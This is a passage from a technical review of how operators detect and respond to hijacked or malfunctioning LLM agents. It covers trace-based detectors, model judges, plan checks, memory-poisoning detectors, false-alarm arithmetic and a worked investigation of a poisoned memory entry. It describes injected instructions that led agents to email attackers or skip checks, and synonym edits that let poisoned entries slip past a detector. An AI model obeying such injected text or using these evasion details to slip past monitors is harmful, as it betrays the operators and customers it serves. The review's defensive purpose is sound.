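| Gemma-3-27B alone | 59.2% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 34.7% |
| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B | 72.2% | 93.3% | 76.7% | 71.3% |

TraceAegis's rules helped most with familiar sequences in the purchasing data. GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of the 150 wrong links alone and 130 with TraceAegis. The smaller Gemma model found only 64 with TraceAegis, so the method depends on how well the model writes and applies the rules.

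When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, recall with GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic data fell from 97% to 58% and precision from 93% to 44%. Without levels, the model merged visits to several departments into one muddled rule. Removing the behavioural rules did much less damage, and recall was still 92%. This is surprising because half the abnormal sessions were supposed to have familiar sequences that only those rules could catch. One possible reason is that these sessions weren't entirely ordinary in structure, as they averaged 6.6 calls, compared with 4.7 in normal sessions.

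TraceAegis was also tested in a security exercise at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before doing the required check. All 140 cases were attacks, so a false-positive rate can't be calculated from this result.

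Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. They note that about half of TraceAegis's test sessions were abnormal, and that the evaluation did not test the detector on changed tools or tasks. A shop would have a far smaller share of abnormal sessions, which would lower the detector's precision.

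The method suits agents with a fixed workflow, like the two in the benchmark. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that the method needs labelled templates for each scenario. The support agent's conversations are much freer. If a customer asks about delivery after getting a refund, the agent calls search_help after issue_refund. Since search_help also starts many sessions, the algorithm would move issue_refund up to the first level. A few such sessions could put all six tools on one level, leaving no order to enforce.

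By design, new sessions can add relations between tools to the learned order but can't remove old ones. If an attack gets into the training data, its sequence stays acceptable until somebody rebuilds the model from clean sessions.

### Asking a model to judge

A language model can also assess a session without any history of normal behaviour to compare it with. At each step, AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The model classifies whether the newest action serves an aim that didn't come from the user. AlignmentCheck flags the session if any action is classified as serving such an aim.

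AlignmentCheck reads tool names and arguments but not the tools' responses. This protects the judge from injected text in a web page or email, although the agent may copy some of that text into an argument. It also prevents the judge from checking where an argument came from. If the agent emails an outside address that the customer didn't mention, the judge can detect that, but it can't tell whether the address came from a courier's official record or an attacker's message.

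A judge can also assess a tool it has never seen if the name and arguments make sense. Trained detectors are worse at this. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors' rankings began to reverse when fewer than about half of the calls used tools from the training data. The unfamiliar tools produced inputs that the detectors had not been trained to interpret.

AlignmentCheck's test doesn't suit every agent, because it assumes that the user's goal is legitimate. That assumption makes sense for a personal assistant that reads strangers' emails. But the support agent's user is a customer, and if a thief openly asks for another customer's address, handing it over matches the user's goal. The shop's judge would also have to compare actions with the shop's own rules.

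Token use is the other obstacle, because a judge that checks every step rereads much of the session each time. In the workplace benchmark described below, each check used about 5,900 tokens. At that rate, checking the support agent's 12,000 daily calls would take about 70 million tokens, slightly more than the 63 million the agent itself processes.

### Rules that decide what the judge reads

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that reduces this cost by checking actions against inexpensive rules before calling the judge. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command with a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context before an outbound transfer. When a rule matches, the system holds the action while the judge, a model, audits it using the task description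 and the agent's recent records. The judge labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the system flags the session, blocks the action and stops the agent.

The researchers didn't write the rules by hand. They started with one rule that sent every action with an outside effect to the auditor. A second model then looked at missed attacks and false alarms and proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The software kept a revision only if it improved this score:

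J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C / C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of safe runs flagged, C is the number of tokens used and C₀ is the number used at the start. Reducing token use to zero would therefore count as much as raising TPR by ten percentage points.

The result was tested on 81 harmful and 68 safe recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the auditor.

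| Set-up | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuning cut token use by 69% compared with auditing everything, but lowered detection by about nine points. It also doubled detection compared with the starting rule, although the auditor looked at far fewer actions. The better instructions probably account for much of that gain.

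The auditor caught ten harmful runs only when it checked every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded as element numbers, so no rule could identify which button the agent had pressed. In the other five, the auditor checked the actions but rated them too mildly.

Some of the detections were accidental. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes refused to process an audit request because the trace contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Refusals account for 14 of the 59 harmful runs that the tuned system flagged, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the provider refused because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word solved the problem. Treating a refusal as an alert is the safer choice, but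 an operator should log refusals separately because they contain no judgement about the agent.

The tuned system's false alarm rate was also unstable, rising from 5.9% to 24.2% on another set of safe runs. In two simulated multi-agent systems, the system caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, and used over 80% fewer tokens. But those harmless runs hardly ever triggered a rule. The support agent, by contrast, issues a refund in a tenth of its sessions, so rules for sensitive actions would send many legitimate sessions to the auditor.

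### Checking calls against a plan

Shavit's main system also uses rules first and a model second, but it takes the rules from the current request instead of past failures. A language model writes a plan before the agent reads anything from outside, so injected text can't change the plan. The plan lists the tools the request should need, their order and any arguments the request specifies. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in about six microseconds.

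In one test, a user asked for a summary of an event and the email addresses of the people invited. The event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker, and the agent followed it. The plan listed only calendar and contact lookups, so the check would have blocked the call to send_email.

On recorded AgentDojo runs, the full check reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks. Many of the false alarms were simple lookups that the plan had omitted. Shavit therefore let the agent read the user's own data freely and sent the remaining flagged calls to a reasoning model. These changes lowered the share of harmless tasks flagged to 21% in the version that checked tools and arguments but not their order. The reasoning model cleared a quarter of the harmless calls it reviewed and none of the 226 harmful ones.

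This approach flagged 76% of injected calls at the same 5% false-positive rate, far more than the user baselines did. It was no better than guessing when another person took over the session, because the newcomer's requests produced new plans that permitted the resulting calls.

The results come from replayed runs of an older model, GPT-4o. When Shavit tried a current model, it followed none of 20 injected instructions, so the system had no successful attacks to stop. The replay also assumes that an agent gives up after a blocked call, whereas a real agent might find another way.

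*Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes a similar approach but also tracks where each argument came from, such as the user's prompt or an untrusted document. Tracking sources could expose a changed email recipient even if the tool and its place in the sequence are normal. A classifier labels each call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous, and only ambiguous calls get a second check. However, the agent supplies the sources with each call. If the model fills them in, an injected instruction could make it name a false source, as with the source field of a memory entry.

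### Google's three layers

Google Cloud sells a layered detector as a managed service. In the first layer, statistical and small machine-learning models flag outliers and filter out most ordinary traffic. In the second, a reasoning system examines the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third layer analyses individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

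The service works in near real time, but only after the agent has acted, so the shop would learn about a bad refund after the money had left. Zhang and colleagues' system can stop the refund, but the customer has to wait for the audit.

Operators have to request access to the service, then enable it for each agent. The service covers only agents built with Google's development kit for Python and deployed on its Agent Runtime, with logs stored in the United States. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-positive rates.

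The more capable layers can examine only the sessions that the first layer passes to them. If the first layer relied on call counts and tool order, the refund email with a changed recipient would look ordinary and might never reach the reasoning system. An operator can test this by planting such a session in the logs of a trial agent. With any hybrid detector, the operator can also send a small random sample of unflagged sessions to the more capable layer. If the shop sampled 1% of its sessions, the judge would read 20 extra sessions a day, and any abnormal ones would show what the first layer was missing.

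## How accurate are the detectors?

In benchmark tests, the best detectors flag more than nine in ten attacked sessions, but they also flag several percent of harmless ones. If attacks are rare, nearly all alerts will be false. Accuracy drops sharply when a detector can't read the text of tool calls or wasn't trained on the agent's tasks.

### Metadata and content

Zavrak (2026) tested both effects in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The software turns each session into a graph with a point for every tool call. A line joins each call to the next one, and another joins any two calls where text from the start of one call's response reappears in the other's arguments. In the kettle session, if lookup_order returned the order number and issue_refund then used it, a line would join those two calls even though the agent made two others in between.

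Zavrak represented the tool calls in two ways. The metadata version uses the tool's name, the length of the response and a number calculated from the arguments. That number helps show whether two calls had the same arguments, but not what they were. In the content version, a small language model converts the arguments and the response into embeddings of 384 numbers each. The model reads only the first 512 characters of each text, so an instruction further down a long document has no effect on its embedding.

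Several kinds of classifier were then trained to separate normal sessions from attacked ones. GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs, combined each call's numbers with those of connected calls before classifying the session. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did not use the graph and received only the average and maximum of each embedding number across the session.

The main dataset was RAS-Eval, which has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing files or setting alarms. The attacks alter a tool's arguments, its responses or both. Zavrak trained the classifiers on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%, so no task appeared in both training and testing.

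GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content, where 0.5 is random guessing. (Zavrak credits the 0.640 to GraphSAGE in one table and to a different graph model, GAT, in another. GAT scored 0.891 with content, so the gap is large either way.) Content helps because these attacks mostly change the text that passes between the agent and its tools, not which tools the agent calls. An operator who logs only metadata to protect customers' privacy therefore loses most of the ability to detect these attacks.

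The table shows results with content on RAS-Eval and on a harder dataset, ATBench.

| Dataset | Classifier | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate (harmless sessions flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| RAS-Eval | Boosted trees | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| ATBench | GraphSAGE | 0.762 | 64.3% | 26.4% |
| ATBench | Boosted trees | 0.758 | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| ATBench | Random forest | 0.784 | 61.3% | 21.1% |

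The boosted trees did best on RAS-Eval even though their input was an average over the calls, which doesn't preserve their order. Order might matter more for other problems, such as a refund issued without first looking up the purchase.

ATBench has about 500 attack sessions and 500 harmless ones, with 2,084 different tools, compared with 34 in RAS-Eval. A typical session has only two or three tool calls, so detectors have less text to judge, and Zavrak describes the attacks as subtler. The best detector on ATBench, a random forest (another combination of decision trees), missed almost four in ten attacks and flagged a fifth of the harmless sessions.

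Recall also depended on what the attacker had changed. In one test on RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE flagged 87% of attacked sessions when both arguments and responses were false, 82% when only the responses were, and 36.8% (21 of 57) when only the arguments were. Replacing one file path with another hardly changes an embedding. A refund confirmation with a changed recipient is also an argument-only attack, so the overall recall figures overstate how often it would be caught. The boosted trees may do better, but 82% of the attacks in RAS-Eval alter both arguments and responses, so their average is a poor guide to how well they detect argument-only attacks.

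### Learning the tasks instead of the attacks

Many researchers split their sessions at random, which puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. When Zavrak did this, the metadata AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 with the same model and training procedure.

The likely reason is that each task uses its own tools. Suppose most of the attacked sessions in a training set involve refunds, and most of the normal ones involve delivery questions. A classifier can score well by treating every call to issue_refund as an attack. With a random split, the test sessions have the same pattern, so this shortcut still works. It fails on a new task because the classifier never learned what an attack looks like. In the support agent's real traffic, the classifier would also flag legitimate refunds.

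Content was less vulnerable to this problem but not immune. Its AUROC was 0.992 with a random split and 0.891 with separate tasks.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) describes a classifier that separated successful memory-poisoning attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. But the data contained only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table of those combinations did just as well. On combinations missing from the training data, the classifier was no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

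Anyone buying a detector should therefore ask whether its test tasks also appeared in training. The shop could run its own check by training the detector on refund and delivery questions, then testing it on changes of address.

### Other limits of Zavrak's study

All the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted one model, glm-4-flash, while the normal sessions came from eight, so a detector might partly be recognising glm-4-flash's writing style instead of the attack. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify the model, but the content still might. There were too few normal sessions with glm-4-flash to repeat the test on that model alone.

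The detectors also need labelled attacks to learn from. Zavrak tried training a model on normal sessions first so that it would need fewer labels, but this gave no reliable advantage. A graph model trained without that first step had an AUROC of 0.800 with 10% of the labels. That 10% covered roughly 350 sessions, about 300 of them attacks, and few operators have 300 known attacks on their own agent.

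All these detectors examine a session only after it ends.

### Two studies of OpenTelemetry traces

Zavrak cites two earlier detectors that read OpenTelemetry traces, one with a false-positive rate of 66.7% and one with "up to 98% detection". Neither figure is much help in predicting how such detectors would perform on real traffic.

The first comes from Del Rosario (2026), *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*. This detector is a language model with eight billion parameters, although Zavrak lists it as boosted trees or a random forest. Del Rosario trained it further on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated. The detector's score on multiple-choice security questions rose from 43% to 74%.

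It did far worse when it had to classify 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 9 of the 15 malicious traces malicious, but also 10 of the 15 harmless ones. It labelled the other 11 suspicious, so an operator who treated "suspicious" as an alert would have received an alert for every trace. One false alarm came from an agent that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. Yet the model rated a session in which an agent read a password file and sent it to "attacker.com" as only suspicious.

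Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks, so the model learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless and showing it examples didn't change the results. Thirty traces are too few to measure an error rate precisely, but enough to show that this model couldn't tell the two groups apart.

The 98% accuracy figure comes from *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) and is the share of all traces the detector classified correctly. The study concerns malfunctions, not attacks. A silent failure is one that produces no clear error message, such as an agent going round in a loop or choosing the wrong tool.

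The researchers collected 4,725 traces from a stock-market assistant (the paper prints 4,275, but its counts sum to 4,725) and 894 from a writing assistant. They trained boosted trees on 16 features, such as the numbers of tokens, steps and tool calls. On the stock-market traces, the trees caught 425 of 438 failures, and the published rates imply one false positive among 271 normal traces. On the writing assistant's traces, they caught 85 of 86 failures but flagged about 6 of 49 normal traces, a false-positive rate of 12%.

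The labelling rule made anomalies easier to detect. The researchers labelled a trace anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, so a detector could recover much of the rule by counting. The features that influenced the detectors most included the numbers of tool calls, total steps and unique steps. Under the same rule, a support session would be anomalous whenever a customer asked about two orders. Each stock-market question also produced nine traces, and the researchers don't say whether they kept each set of nine together when they split the data, so the detector may have learned some of the questions.

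Operators who lack labelled failures could use a method called SVDD, which learns from normal traces alone. It still reached 96.5% accuracy on the stock-market data, with about 9 false alarms among the 271 normal traces.

The failures both methods missed were short sessions that took a wrong path without a loop or an error. Pathak and colleagues also list answers that omit requested information as a silent failure, but their labels don't include it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that such omissions are hard to find because the session still looks like ordinary text and tool use. It cites a test of five model judges, each with five styles of prompt, on agents that wrongly appeared to have succeeded. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65.

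### What happens when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on how common attacks are:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of sessions that outsiders attack, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate.

If outsiders attack two of the support agent's 2,000 daily sessions, π is 0.001. Zavrak's boosted trees, with a recall of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 0.071, would flag an average of 1.9 attacked sessions and 142 harmless ones a day. Their precision would be about 1.3%, or one real attack in every 78 alerts.

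In RAS-Eval, where 86% of the sessions are attacks, the same two rates give a precision of about 99%. Other test sets have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that attacks make up 38.7% of one of Agent-Sentry's test sets and 81.2% of another, and that anomalies make up 45.5% of the main test set for the detector Trajectory Guard.

The figure of 142 false alerts a day is uncertain because the false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across Zavrak's three splits. The shop might easily get 80 or 200 instead. At 142 a day, if an attack came only once a month, the shop would have to go through about 4,300 false alerts to find it.

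Better recall would barely improve precision, which would be only 1.4% even if the detector caught every attack at the same false-positive rate. The shop needs fewer false positives. It can get them by raising the score at which the detector flags a session, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Zavrak reports recall at only one threshold for each classifier, so the last two rows of this table are estimates. They assume that the scores of harmless and attacked sessions follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.975, that assumption predicts a recall of 90% at the measured false-positive rate, close to the actual 92.7%.

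| False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks flagged per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% (measured) | 92.7% | 1.9 | 142 | 1.3% |
| 1% (estimated) | 67% | 1.3 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.1% (estimated) | 38% | 0.8 | 2 | 27% |

At the strictest setting, the shop would have only two or three alerts to read a day but would miss most attacks. A better detector that kept 92.7% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate would have 48% precision.

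The alternative is to run a second, more expensive check on only the flagged sessions, as a layered detector does. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real attacks and only 5% of the false alerts. The shop would then get 1.7 real alerts and 7 false ones a day, a precision of 19%, and the second check would run on 144 sessions instead of 2,000.

This calculation assumes that the second check clears harmless sessions just as reliably when the first check has wrongly flagged them. But both checks might wrongly flag the same sessions, such as a legitimate refund for 100 kettles. Shavit's reasoning model cleared only a quarter of the harmless calls it reviewed. If the shop's second check did no better, 106 false alerts a day would remain, and the precision would rise only to 1.7%.

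A precision of 1.3% is still 13 times better than chance. An employee who read 144 randomly chosen sessions a day would find an attack about once a week, while the 144 that the detector flags each day would contain nearly two attacks. But reading the flagged sessions would take 12 hours a day, at five minutes each.

### Have researchers tested detectors on memory?

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. They found only three that were mainly about memory poisoning, and called anomalies in memory usage "a less-explored area". However, their August 2026 review covers papers only up to December 2025, and several researchers have tested memory detectors since then.

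Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, describes a detector that checks each entry before the software stores it. A poisoned entry has to resemble users' questions, or the software won't retrieve it. MEMSAD therefore compares the new entry with recent questions and calculates

s = ½ × (highest similarity) + ½ × (average similarity)

It rejects the entry if s is more than two standard deviations above the average for known harmless entries.

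At this threshold, MEMSAD flagged 40% of the entries from MINJA, 20% of those from an attack called InjecMEM, and none of those from AgentPoison. It caught all of the AgentPoison entries when Gowda included the attack's trigger phrase in the calibration, but a real operator wouldn't know that phrase. Under other test conditions, it flagged 80% or more of the MINJA entries. Replacing about four or five words per entry with synonyms let 80% to 100% of the entries past the detector without making the software less likely to retrieve them.

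MEMSAD's advantage is that it raised no false alarms on Gowda's 1,000 synthetic entries. The statistical upper limit on its false-positive rate was 0.4%, which would mean at most four false alerts a day among the support agent's 1,000 daily memory writes. But a support agent's real entries may resemble customers' questions more closely than the synthetic ones do.

Leong tried to detect poisoning from behaviour instead, by flagging sessions in which an agent reads its memory and then sends an email. Unpoisoned agents also do this. Across 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, or about 490 to 1,150 a day at the shop's volume. With an added check for outside recipients, it still flagged 45% of legitimate external emails. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the recommendation.

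The same study shows that detection depends heavily on what the software records. Leong built a version of MINJA in which the agent searched its memory with a tool, and the log showed it reading the poisoned entry in all 80 successful attacks. When the software inserted the entry into the prompt automatically, the log of tool calls showed this in none of 141 attacks. The support agent's software also inserts entries automatically, so the shop would need that software's search_memory spans to connect an entry with an action.

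An operator can also audit the store after an attack. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that looks for entries that are both influential and unlike the rest. On a question-answering test, it stopped the attack completely when 10% or 15% of the entries were poisoned, but broke down at 24% and above, where the false entries supported one another. Thirty poisoned entries in the support agent's store would be only 0.1%, well within the range where the method should work best, but the test did not show whether it can find so few among 30,000.

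These detectors all look for poisoning. There is even less evidence on detecting malfunctions from memory records. In the closest test, by Gupta and colleagues, classifiers gave false alarms more often than not on healthy memory stores. The alarms for a failed expiry job are based on arithmetic that is sound if the shop's assumptions about its traffic are right, but no study discussed here has measured the error rates of these alarms on a real memory store.

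### Evidence from production

None of these studies reports both recall and a false-positive rate from a deployed agent's ordinary traffic. Zavrak plans to test on real attack logs when they become available, and warns that attacks in production may differ from those in the benchmarks. Del Rosario lists a 90-day pilot in two or three companies as future work. Hossain and colleagues conclude that tools for monitoring agents as they run still lack empirical validation. The security exercise with TraceAegis took place at a company but included only attacks.

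The benchmarks are also too small to confirm the low false-positive rates that an operator needs. Each of Zavrak's RAS-Eval tests had about 120 harmless sessions, so a rate of 7.1% means about nine false alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tested a tool for finding unauthorised agents on office computers, reports no false alarms in nine harmless episodes. A detector that wrongly flags 28% of harmless episodes on average would still get that result about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

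The support agent handles that many in a day and a half, so the shop can measure a detector's false-positive rate better than the researchers could. It could run the detector for a week without acting on the alerts. Since nearly all of the 14,000 sessions would be harmless, the share flagged would be close to the false-positive rate.

Recall is harder to measure, because the shop doesn't know which of its sessions outsiders have attacked. It could plant attacks in a copy of the agent whose tools have no real effect and count how many the detector flags. With 100 planted attacks and a true recall of 93%, the measured recall would usually be within about five percentage points of the true figure. But it would apply only to the kinds of attack the staff had thought to plant.

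## What should happen after an alert?

An alert can have many causes, so an operator first has to decide who should investigate it and how soon. AWS recommends a different response for each of three types of anomaly. A performance anomaly, such as slow responses, should start an automated investigation. A behavioural anomaly, such as a rising escalation rate, should go to a person for review. A security anomaly should be escalated immediately. AWS warns that staff who have to treat every anomaly as equally urgent start to ignore real problems.

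The operator often can't tell at first which kind of anomaly it has. Forty calls to lookup_customer in one session could be caused by a slow database or by someone stealing data. A sensible rule is to route the alert by what the calls could have done. If they all timed out, an automated investigation is enough. If they returned forty customers' records, the security team should look at the session, even if the cause turns out to be a bug.

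Four questions narrow the causes quickly:

- Was there a release? AWS recommends showing deployments and anomalies on the same dashboard, because a change that begins with a release and affects every session probably comes from the release.
- Which sessions does it affect? A problem in one session suggests something in that conversation, and a problem in every session that uses one tool suggests the tool.
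- Which identity made the calls? Calls that use the agent's credentials but appear in no trace may come from someone who stole them.
- Which memory entries did the software retrieve beforehand?

Skipping the last question can lead to the wrong fix. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted false company policies in a memory store that three agents shared. The agents then put customers' identification numbers in reports where they didn't belong. An existing method that uses logs to find the cause of a failure attributed all 64 test cases to the model, although memory had caused every one. A company that believed this diagnosis might retrain the model and leave the planted policy in the store. The test included no failures caused by the model, so it can't show how often the method diagnoses those correctly.

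### Containment, step by step

For serious alerts, AWS recommends a containment sequence that software can run automatically:

1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. Warn the workflows that depend on the agent.

Responders should save a copy of the agent's memory and session state before revoking its credentials, because revoking them changes the evidence. Calls in progress fail, the model may react to the errors, and the software may close the sessions and discard their state. Responders also have to store the copy somewhere the agent can't write. *MemMark* (2026) considers break-ins where the intruder controls the logs, which may leave a final copy of the memory store as the only lasting evidence.

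The drawback is that the agent can keep acting while the software copies its store. The support agent makes about eight tool calls a minute and issues a refund every seven minutes. Its store takes up less than 200 megabytes, so copying it should take well under a minute, and the delay would rarely let a bad refund through. An agent copying a customer database to an outside server could do far more damage in that time.

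Some researchers therefore put revocation first. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists revoking credentials and blocking outgoing connections before taking snapshots. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also starts with cutting off access and making shared storage read-only, because this works even when nobody knows where the malicious instruction is. The shop could get most of both benefits by immediately blocking issue_refund and send_email, then copying the memory and sessions, then revoking everything else.

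Revocation comes before the warning because the agent can do harm until its credentials stop working. After the warning, other workflows use a circuit breaker to switch to a fallback. If the shop's warehouse agent depends on the support agent, it might fall back to queuing replacement requests for staff. Because the warning comes last, the warehouse agent may get a few errors before it switches, so AWS advises building workflows that can handle an agent's sudden absence.

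AWS attaches a policy to the agent's role that denies every action, and keeps the role so that investigators can examine it. Stopping the agent's process isn't enough, because anyone, or an automatic restart, can start it again with the same identity and permissions, and a thief who has copied the credentials doesn't need the process. The policy covers only services that check the role, so if the support agent's software also holds a password for an outside payment company, the shop has to cancel that password separately.

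### Finding the entry responsible

Restarting the agent or replacing its model does not remove a poisoned entry from the long-term store, so the next session with a matching request will retrieve it again.

An investigator can find the entry by replaying the bad session with each retrieved entry removed in turn. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives an example in which the most suspicious-looking entry is a decoy and a normal-looking one supplies a malicious payment address. Removing entries would identify the malicious one even though reading them would mislead the investigator. The method needs at least one replay per entry, and may need more because a model's output varies. For the support agent, testing five entries with ten replays without each, plus ten with all of them, would take 60 replays. These would use about 1.9 million tokens, or 3% of what the agent processes in a day.

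Ahad and colleagues' version of this test identified the responsible entry 87.5% of the time, with no false alarms. *MemAudit* found removal less reliable on its own. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, where a fifth of the entries were poisoned, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Deleting the entries that scored worst in replays reduced the success rate to 32%. Adding a second score, for entries that contradict similar ones, reduced it to zero. Deleting the same number of entries at random resulted in a 74% success rate.

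The investigator can check for poisoned memory entries that support one another by replaying the session with no entries and then adding them back one at a time.

### Tracing what came from it

By the time an operator finds a poisoned entry, the agent may have written others that were influenced by it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing harmful stored skills recovered little of an agent's lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those skills recovered more of it, but not all.

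Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a procedure in which software follows the provenance links from the bad entry to all its descendants and withdraws the whole group before repairing anything. It then rebuilds what it can from sound sources and restores only the items that pass validation. In their tests, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available to the agent after a change to the source. Withdrawing the group first reduced this to zero, but only because the researchers supplied complete provenance. When they deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, because one missing link can hide a whole branch of descendants.

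Listing every possible parent avoids missing links but makes the group very large. If the shop treats every retrieved entry as a parent of whatever the session writes, an average entry would have about two descendants after a week and nearly 150 after a month, because the descendants have descendants too. *Forget the Lineage* measured a more extreme case, where the model read earlier summaries while writing new ones. In that case, forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 74.8% of the derived memories.

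Much of what is deleted can't be rebuilt. After deletions, Zhao and colleagues' system restored 22.4% of the repair candidates on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. An operator may therefore prefer to withdraw all the descendants at first and have a person release the harmless ones.

### Quarantine and rollback

Quarantine means keeping an entry as evidence while preventing the agent from using it. Labeling the entry as revoked may not be enough to prevent its use. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement, then asked ordinary questions. Two configurations, Graphiti with its default settings and Mem0 with a filter switched off, returned policies that their own records marked as revoked. Agents using them took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this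 only to 37.2%, because the prompt didn't show which facts were outdated. When a filter removed revoked entries before the model saw them, agents never took the unsafe action in 1,620 trials.

A third system, Zep, recorded the revocation but didn't pass it to the application, so the application couldn't use it to filter entries. The shop could avoid relying on labels by moving suspect entries to a separate store that the agent's software never searches.

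The operator must also deal with sessions that have already read the entry. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that deleting a record leaves summaries, planned tool calls and the model's cached working data untouched. They instead return the session to a checkpoint from before the entry arrived and replay the rest without it. This worked as well as a full reset and recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens. The support agent's sessions are short enough that the shop can end them and start again.

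The alternative to quarantine is rollback, which replaces the whole store with an earlier copy. *MemAudit* suggests it when poisoning is too widespread for its own method. Rollback doesn't need a complete record of descendants, but it loses everything the agent has learned since the copy was made. If the shop went back three weeks, it would lose 21,000 entries, and of the 30,000 in the old copy, only about 9,000 would still be within their 30-day lifetime. Rollback could also bring back outdated addresses and data that customers had asked the shop to erase. If the attacker planted the entry earlier than the shop thinks, the old copy may contain it too.

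Neither method can undo a sent email or a refund, and neither proves that the agent has recovered. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats blocking a harmful action, repairing an entry and repairing anything derived from it as separate outcomes. Before claiming recovery, an operator should test whether the bad influence is gone. Thirty replays without the bad action would be some evidence of recovery, but a fault that appears in 10% of sessions would still pass that test about 4% of the time.

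Research offers little help in choosing between these methods. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the literature on attacks against agents. Only 14 corrected a compromised system, and only two concerned recovery.

### A new entry and an unknown address

Suppose the shop gets an alert on Wednesday morning because the support agent has emailed 12 copies of refund confirmations to an address that isn't in any customer's record. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, divide such an investigation into four steps: locate the suspicious event, trace it back to its source, trace its effects forward, and judge it by attributes such as permission and trust. They used this method to reconstruct four staged attacks, including one that went from poisoned memory to a misused tool. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't measure how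 often it would fail.

The investigator starts with the tool records, which contain the 12 session identifiers. She looks these up in the memory records and finds that the software retrieved the same entry in all 12 sessions before the agent sent the email. The entry is an instruction to copy refund confirmations to a courier's claims desk, and it includes the address. She then reverses the search to see what happened in other refund sessions since Monday, when the agent wrote the entry.

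| Refund sessions since Monday | Sent a copy to the address | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the entry | 12 | 2 |
| Did not retrieve it | 0 | 386 |

From the tool records alone, the investigator could not have told whether the cause was a faulty release, stolen credentials or a poisoned entry. A faulty release would probably have affected some of the other 386 sessions, and the release log has no changes since last week. The gateway's records match the traces, so nobody seems to have used the credentials elsewhere. To confirm that the entry is the cause, the investigator replays one of the sessions ten times with the entry and ten times without it. The agent sends the copy in nine of the replays with the entry and in none of the others.

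She still doesn't know whether this is an attack. The entry's write record links it to a session on Monday in which a customer pasted a notice supposedly from the courier. The investigator calls the courier on a number the shop already has, and the courier doesn't recognise the address. That makes memory poisoning the best explanation, though the customer may have believed a notice that someone else wrote.

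Other findings would have pointed to a fault:

| Finding | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The emails began with a release, with or without the entry | A bug in the release |
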